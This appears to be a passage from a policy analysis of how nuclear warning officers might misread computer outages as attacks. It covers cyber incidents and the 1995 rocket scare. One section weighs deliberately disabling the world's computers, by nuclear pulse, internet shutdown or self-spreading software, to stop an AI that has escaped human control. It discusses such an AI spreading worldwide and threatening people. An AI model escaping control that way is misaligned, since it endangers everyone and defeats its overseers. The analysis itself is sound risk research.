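| Iran, 22 June 2025 | Iran's air defenses did not appear to see the American aircraft | What Cyber Command contributed |
| Caracas, 3 January 2026 | American "expertise" turned off the lights | How much was hacking and how much was physical damage |
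| Iran, 28 February 2026 | Cyber and space units acted first against sensors and communications | How long the effects lasted, and how much of the internet loss was Iran's own doing |

American officials had reason to exaggerate, since a reputation for switching off an enemy's defenses is useful in the next crisis. They also had reason to conceal details that would help other countries repair the weakness. Their statements are good evidence that the United States tries to blind an opponent at the start of an operation, but they don't reliably show how well it succeeded.

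### What people could have known at the time

Military preparations were the clearest difference between the attacks and the accidents. Russia had put well over 100,000 troops around Ukraine before the satellite modems failed. The United States had spent months gathering ships and aircraft near Venezuela, and built up its forces again before the second attack on Iran. The signs were more mixed in June 2025. Washington had begun withdrawing embassy staff from the region, but American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June. There is no report of comparable preparations against the United States before the accidents of 2024 and November 2026.

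Political tension was a poorer guide to whether an outage was an attack. In November 2026 a war was in progress and an important summit was two days away, yet the outages still seem to have been accidents. A busy government can nearly always find an event on the calendar that would explain the timing of an attack.

How quickly the company accepted responsibility was more useful for telling an accident from an attack in 2024 than in 2026. CrowdStrike's customers knew within hours which file to delete, and a fast, specific answer that customers can test is much harder to fake. Microsoft could not have admitted fault so quickly because it did not yet know what was wrong. Viasat was also silent about the cause for days after it was attacked, so a slow answer from a vendor is compatible with an accident or an attack.

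In all the deliberate attacks, explosions began at about the same time as the disruption, so nobody in Kyiv or Caracas had to work out what was happening from failed modems or a power cut alone. After the CrowdStrike update and the November outages, hours passed without any explosions. Waiting an hour would have been enough to classify all of these cases correctly. An hour is too long for launch under attack, but a government that trusts its submarines to survive and retaliate can wait that long.

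Venezuela's government may also have mistaken an accident for an attack. In March 2019 most of the country lost power for several days. The government blamed an American cyberattack, while independent engineers blamed a failing transmission line and years of neglect. President Maduro had political reasons to blame Washington and may not have believed the accusation. Even if he did, Venezuela had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

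### When a rival is spared

An attacker normally tries to protect its own systems, so officers have good reason to ask who else has lost service. Suppose a rival's systems would keep working in 9 of 10 attacks by that rival, but in only 3 of 10 accidents. Learning that the rival still has service then triples the odds that the outage was an attack by that rival rather than an accident.

But an accidental software failure mostly affects the countries that buy the software. If the rival buys almost nothing from the vendor whose product failed, an accident will also spare it about 9 times in 10, and an officer learns nothing from seeing that it is unharmed. This was roughly the situation in the CrowdStrike outage. As Russia and China replace more Western software with their own, ordinary Western failures will spare them more often. A senator or a president will find the pattern as suspicious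 as ever, even though it will be weaker evidence of an attack. A watch officer would therefore benefit from a paper list of the products his rivals use.

A failure that hits everyone can still be an attack. In June 2017, the malicious software NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disrupted businesses in Russia, including the oil company Rosneft. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. An attacker can lose control of its weapon and damage its own country, so an officer who sees Russian companies in trouble can't rule out Russia as the source.

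Countries will draw different lessons from these cases. The outages American officers have lived through mostly had ordinary causes, such as a data file or a router in Arkansas. Their counterparts in Pyongyang, Moscow and Beijing have watched the United States announce that it blinds an enemy before it strikes, and the strike in Caracas ended with the capture of a head of state. They would be right to infer that an American attack would probably begin with a blackout. That doesn't make any given blackout likely to be an attack, because accidental outages are much more common. A North Korean officer who had just lost contact with Kim Jong Un would find that distinction hard to make.

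## Disabling the world's computers on purpose: what each method would show on warning screens

A few writers on AI risk have discussed deliberately disabling the world's computers, either to stop an AI system that had escaped human control or to keep anyone from building one. Whoever did this might have no quarrel with any other country, but warning officers elsewhere would not know that and would have to judge the event from their sensors and telephones.

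### "Burn all GPUs"

The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expected that soon after one group learned to build such an AI, others would too, and one of them would destroy the world. He concluded that the first group would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop everyone else. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run AI.

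He imagined microscopic machines seeking out the chips, and thought it would be needlessly hard to make an AI do that safely. His prepared reply to anyone shocked by the idea was "I don't actually advocate doing that". He meant the example as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would require.

Yudkowsky's denial covers only the example. He still believes that something of roughly that size is necessary, and he wrote that every real candidate he knew of was too far outside accepted opinion to propose. He also remarked that nobody would get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, "because people will notice," and those people would include foreign militaries.

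Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have since proposed a quite different approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would agree to halt dangerous AI development while keeping today's safe applications. Those that signed would know why the chips were going out of use.

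### Vermeer's three options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025; RAND PE-A4361-1) is a more practical assessment. Vermeer assumes a catastrophe is already under way, in which an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens people everywhere and the survival of the American government. He examines three responses with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice: HEMP, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI tools.

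A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) begins when gamma rays from a nuclear explosion knock electrons off air molecules high in the atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, making them emit a burst of electromagnetic energy. Vermeer focuses mainly on the first and fastest part of the pulse, which can reach 50,000 volts per meter. That puts about 500 volts across a wire one centimeter long, possibly enough to ruin the small components attached to it. But a metal-sided building without windows would weaken the field tenfold, leaving 50 volts across the same wire, and large data centers may well have such shielding. A slower part of the pulse damages power lines and transformers, so the attack might wreck the electricity supply but leave many computers intact.

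Disabling the world's computers with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions would also take many weapons. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but the field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. At that rate, covering all of the world's land would take about 1,500, close to the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere must recover between them.

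Vermeer sets out four conditions for a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) to be worth considering. The pulse would have to do enough damage, which nobody can know without trying it. There would have to be enough suitable weapons. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight the AI. And nuclear-armed rivals would have to refrain from a massive counterattack. He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. On the fourth condition, he writes that without communication between governments and credible signals of intent, the action "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and he expects even partner countries might respond in kind.

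Shutting down the internet would involve no weapons, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considered the systems that direct traffic between networks and turn names into addresses, and the physical cables and exchanges. Depending on the approach, he found that the United States would need control over many foreign companies, that a capable AI could get around the damage, or that the job was too big to do without near-unanimous international agreement. He thought AI tools were more promising but highly speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers everywhere and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete the AI.

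*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), by one of the reviewers of Vermeer's paper, separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". An act as destructive as HEMP could make sense only in the first kind. A president might find it very hard to tell which kind he faced, and a foreign government might not believe there was a rogue AI at all.

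### What a high-altitude explosion has meant since the Cold War

In the early 1960s the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometers above Johnston Island in the Pacific and destroyed a commercial telecommunications system in Hawaii, 1,400 kilometers away, according to Government Executive's *Commission finds U.S. vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse attack* (2008). *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2018), a report by a commission that Congress set up, describes the main American fear of the Cold War, that the Soviet Union would use a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to suppress the national command and its ability to retaliate before Soviet warheads hit silos and cities.

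The Pentagon put great effort into making its command system and nuclear forces able to survive an electromagnetic pulse. Graham and Pry (2017) told Congress in *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack* that nobody made a comparable effort for civilian power and telephones. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Vulnerability to a Different Nuclear Threat* explains that only the Soviet Union could have made such an attack, and that it would have led to nuclear war, so there was little point in protecting a power grid that the war would soon destroy. Planners regarded a pulse over the United States as the start of a nuclear war.

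Russian officers have had the same fear about the United States, which helps explain their alarm at the Norwegian research rocket of January 1995. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects Russian accounts of the incident. According to one, from the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda in 2014, an American Trident missile on a similar path could have exploded at high altitude and temporarily disabled Russia's warning radars, and Russians saw this as one way the Americans might begin a massive attack. In another account, the military soon reported that the rocket was not approaching Russian territory and so could not blind the radars.

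The 1995 incident was probably less dangerous than people commonly believe. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached President Boris Yeltsin, and he found it plausible that officials staged the famous nuclear briefcase scene the next day. He rated the incident 3 out of 10 for seriousness. He thought Russia would not launch anything in response to a single missile.

Russia's usual practice of waiting for nuclear explosions on its own soil makes it less likely to mistake a rocket or blank screens for an attack. It offers much less protection against misreading HEMP, because a nuclear explosion produces the pulse. Exposing a tenth of Russia's 17 million square kilometers to a strong pulse would take about 17 such explosions. A cautious general might point out that they had happened in near-space and had not hit anything, but they would still be very close to the proof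 of nuclear attack that the system waits for.

Some analysts doubt that a high-altitude explosion would bring a full nuclear reply. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, by two American army officers, describes it as a "less provocative option" than an explosion on the ground, because no significant blast and very little radiation would reach people below. The loss of power would still cause suffering and eventually deaths. The paper's view is reasonable for a single explosion in a regional war, where the victim can see that nothing else is coming, but less so for dozens of explosions across several continents.

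### Four failures compared

Four events could leave a large part of the world without working computers: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack on a rogue AI, an internet shutdown, the destruction of AI chips alone, and a failure of all general computing, including military systems. Nobody has tested how a warning crew would respond to any of them, so the table's entries are inferred from how sensors, links and alert rules normally work.

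| What officers could learn | HEMP | Internet shutdown | AI chips only | All computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launches | Many, on satellites and then radars | None, on working sensors | None, if no one uses missiles | Unknown |
| Nuclear explosions | Many, high above the ground | None | None | Unknown, except for what people see and hear |
| Command links | Hardened links mostly survive, with radio interruptions | Dedicated military links work | Most links work | Perhaps a few old or isolated ones |
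| The rival's condition | Uneven damage, hard to assess quickly | Fairly easy to see | Clear within days | Almost impossible to see |
| Alert measures in the first hour | Leaders evacuate, bombers scatter, a president considers launching | Conference calls, extra staff, tighter network defenses | Guards at data centers, urgent intelligence work | Crews go to their weapons and await orders that may not come |

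#### HEMP

No missiles were coming during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and working sensors could eventually show this. In a HEMP attack, satellites would detect real launches and radars would track real warheads, which would satisfy the two-sensor rule. A telephone call to the radar crew would make things worse by confirming the warheads. Officers would correctly detect the attack but misunderstand its purpose.

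The number of missiles would not help operators rule out a first strike either. In 1983, Petrov could dismiss a warning of five missiles because five seemed too few for a first strike, but a volley of 150 would be plausible as one.

An officer could not tell in time from the warheads' paths that they would explode at high altitude. According to CSIS, the pulse is strongest from explosions at about 75 kilometers. Until a warhead reached that height, it would look much like any other. Descending at 7 kilometers a second and an angle of 25 degrees, it would then be only about 25 seconds from the ground.

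Vermeer's "exactly" is a bit too strong for the event as a whole. A disarming strike would target silos, submarine ports and command posts, while a strike on a rogue AI would target data centers and power supplies, some of them in neutral countries and some in the United States. An analyst with a complete plot of the explosions and an hour to study it might well notice how odd the targets were. But each country's officers would mainly be watching the warheads coming toward them, and would have only minutes to interpret what they saw.

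The first explosions would also make it harder to watch for later ones. Radiation from a high-altitude explosion disturbs the air, and CSIS reports that this can interrupt radio signals for seconds to hours, depending on the frequency. Radars also use radio signals, and an officer whose radar had just stopped working would have to consider that a second wave was following the first, as he would have been trained to expect. Because the explosions would have to be staggered, more would occur while he was considering this.

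#### An internet shutdown

If the internet were disabled, the warning satellites and radars should keep working and show an empty sky, so officers would have positive evidence that no missiles were coming. The main difficulty would be finding out what had happened, because experts, companies and foreign ministries all use the internet.

The failure might also spread gradually, because many computers keep local copies of internet addresses. Vermeer expects that if the central name directory went down, most lookups would fail only after about a day. Officials watching hospitals and banks drop out one after another could think an attacker was moving from target to target.

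Russian and Chinese officials would probably suspect Washington, because nine of the twelve organizations that run the internet's central directory are American. Russia and China have both worked on keeping their national networks running when cut off from the rest of the world. If those networks kept running, American officials would have reason to suspect them too. Damage to undersea cables would be more alarming than a software failure, because some of the cables carry military communications and navies have long cut cables in wartime.

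Vermeer's AI tools would raise similar suspicions for a different reason. To work, they would have to break into computers all over the world without permission. A Chinese technician who found American software copying itself through a military network could not easily tell whether it was hunting a rogue AI or preparing an attack, and the difference might not matter to him because the Americans would have access to the network either way.

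#### AI chips only

Disabling GPUs would look the mildest on a warning screen. No missile would fly, most telephones would work, and the older equipment in the nuclear command system has little need for AI chips. But if literally all GPUs were disabled, some officers might lose their displays while the sensors and computers behind them were fine, because graphics chips also draw the pictures on ordinary monitors.

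The danger would come later, when governments worked out that somebody had reached every chip in the world, including those inside guarded military buildings. Anyone able to do that could presumably do the same to the electronics in a missile. A government might conclude that it had a deterrent only as long as the unknown party allowed it to, and could respond by seeking terms or by wanting to use its weapons while it still had them. Yudkowsky notes that an AI able to burn the chips could also build nanotechnology, and that any act of this kind requires a dangerous level of capability.

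The United States would probably lose the most, since its companies own a very large share of the world's AI chips. That would be some evidence of American innocence, unless Chinese leaders believed that Washington had kept some chips in reserve. The argument would be bitter and could last weeks, but that would be far better than leaders having only minutes to judge who was responsible.

#### All general computing

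If every processor failed, including those in missiles, aircraft and submarines, hardly anyone could start a nuclear war. Commanders would not know this, but their mistakes would have little effect until someone repaired some of these systems.

A nearly complete failure would be worse. Hardened launch links might outlast the warning network, leaving a country able to launch missiles but not to detect them. An officer without a working screen would see no launches, whether or not there had been any. His best evidence might be whether there was a flash from a nuclear explosion, which people outside the building could see as well as he could.

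Gathering the decision-makers would be difficult. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026) reports that in a 1977 exercise, with everything working, Defense Secretary Harold Brown could not get all the regional commanders and the Joint Chiefs onto a secure call, and several commanders could not reach their secure telephones in the time allowed. In a global computing failure, a president might end up deciding with whoever was in the room.

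HEMP is clearly the most dangerous of the four because it gives officers strong and accurate evidence of a nuclear attack. A nearly complete failure of computing comes second. The other two are harder to rank. An internet shutdown would cause more confusion on the first day, but the loss of the chips might do more lasting damage to a government's confidence in its weapons.

### Would an attacker disable itself?

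The most reassuring argument in a global failure is that a country planning a first strike would not disable its own computers, so if every country's computers are down, nobody is attacking. This argument is fairly strong, because a government that lost its banks, ports and power supply along with its enemy's would have gained nothing. An internet shutdown that hit every large economy would look more like an accident or an act of madness than a strategy.

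But the argument works only for officers who know that the other side's computers are down too, and the worse the failure, the less they can know. To see whether Moscow's lights are on, an American analyst needs a working satellite, ground station and computer to process the image, and in a general failure he would not have all three. He would be left with a dead telephone line, which he would also have if only the American end had failed.

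Either government could start a war, so both need reassurance that the other has suffered as badly. If each has a 1 in 5 chance (an invented figure) of finding this out within an hour, and those chances are independent, there is only a 1 in 25 chance that both will.

A blackout in both countries would not prove that the United States was unable to attack. The American military hardened its nuclear forces against electromagnetic pulse but left civilian systems mostly unprotected, so the United States could black out its own cities and still fire its missiles. A Russian officer who learned that Chicago was dark would still not know the condition of the American silos and submarines, and no government would willingly reveal that during a crisis.

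CSIS also disputes the idea that a high-altitude explosion hurts its user as much as its target. The United States depends on satellites more than most countries do. The user could also choose to detonate the weapon at around 30 kilometers, which would produce a considerable pulse on the ground below but do little harm to satellites, so Russia could hit the United States without much damage to itself. Higher up, one explosion could affect up to 20 percent of the satellites in low orbit, and most countries could not avoid losing some of their own. A government losing a war might still think those losses worthwhile. Edelman takes seriously the reports that Russia might detonate a nuclear weapon in space to disable American satellites, including those that watch for missile launches.

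Symmetry is therefore good evidence in an internet shutdown, when governments can still observe each other. It is weak evidence in a HEMP attack, and in a general failure almost nobody would have that evidence.

### Announcing it first

The obvious remedy is for a government to tell everyone what it is doing before it disables the world's computers. A government that had suffered an accident could also tell everyone, once it knew what had happened.

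Norway's foreign ministry announced the 1995 rocket launch a month ahead, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway notified more than 30 countries, according to one of the accounts that Russia Matters collected. The message never reached the Russian radar crews. The Nuclear Museum considers a bureaucratic error the most likely reason. A Russian journalist added that the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather.

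This announcement was about as easy as one could be, because it concerned one unarmed rocket in peacetime, with a month's notice and working telephones across Europe. A president facing a rogue AI might have an hour to give notice, and the message would have to pass from a foreign ministry to the officers on watch before the first launch. The AI might be able to block the message or forge others.

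Warning Russia in advance would help only if its leaders believed the warning. The American president could telephone Moscow to say that he was about to explode 17 nuclear weapons above Russia, that they were aimed at a computer program, and that Russia should not react, but an attacker would say the same. Russian leaders already have reasons to expect the worst. High Frontier, an American group that campaigns for missile defense, says foreign powers are convinced that the United States has contingency plans for a nuclear EMP attack and would be willing to carry them out in many circumstances. The group has an interest in making the threat of EMP sound large, but the Russian accounts of 1995 are consistent with its claim.

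The call would be more believable if Russia had already found the same AI in its own networks and was losing to it, because its leaders would then have evidence that did not come from Washington. Even so, they might prefer to explode the weapons over Russia themselves. If each nuclear-armed government exploded weapons only above its own territory, no radar would show foreign warheads coming in, which would remove the most frightening part of the event. Countries without nuclear weapons would still have to let another government explode weapons above them. Arranging any of this during the crisis seems hopeless, which is close to Vermeer's own conclusion that options that depend on other governments exist only if they are planned in advance.

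If the loss is accidental, nobody knows the cause in the first hours, so a government can announce only that its systems have failed and it doesn't know why. That could still be useful, particularly if the government added something others could check, but many governments would hate to admit it.

### Alert on both sides

The 1995 rocket alarmed only Russia, whereas a shared computing outage would alarm both Russia and the United States at the same time. Accounts differ on how far the 1995 alarm went. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Russia's strategic forces immediately went on high alert, while Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, reported that the alert did not even reach the launch crews. In either case, the United States had no reason to raise its own alert, so Russian officers had no American alert to observe.

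In one possible sequence, American officers lose most of their networks and, as a precaution, send bomber crews to their aircraft and get a command plane into the air. Russian officers, who have also lost most of their networks, order mobile missiles out of their garrisons because an attacker could easily find them there. Both orders are sensible and defensive. An hour later, a surviving American satellite detects the Russian missile trucks on the road, and a Russian listening post detects the command plane. Each side knows its own precautions were innocent but has to guess at the other's reasons, and an enemy that had caused the outage would make the same moves.

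How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that every step up by one side leads the other to take *r* steps in reply, on average. One initial step then produces a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

steps, as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2 and the matter soon dies down. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10. At 1 or above, the steps never stop adding up. In a shared outage both governments take a first step unprompted, which doubles the total. The bigger effect is on *r* itself. In ordinary times an officer who sees a bomber take off can consult an exercise schedule or call someone, and most takeoffs turn out to need no reply. If he can do neither, he will answer more of them.

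If neither side could see the other's forces, this particular spiral would stop, though officers might still react to trucks they imagined. The worst condition is again a partial failure, in which each side can see the other's forces moving but cannot ask why.

Checking telephone lines, calling in extra staff and waking senior officers are less likely to alarm other countries because they can't be seen from abroad. Moving a president to an aircraft or rushing submarines out of port can be seen, and a government would also do both before striking first. In the first hour, a commander could begin with the invisible measures if he trusted his nuclear-armed submarines already at sea to survive an attack. Pakistan and North Korea have no such submarines, so their commanders would feel far more pressure to move their missiles at once.
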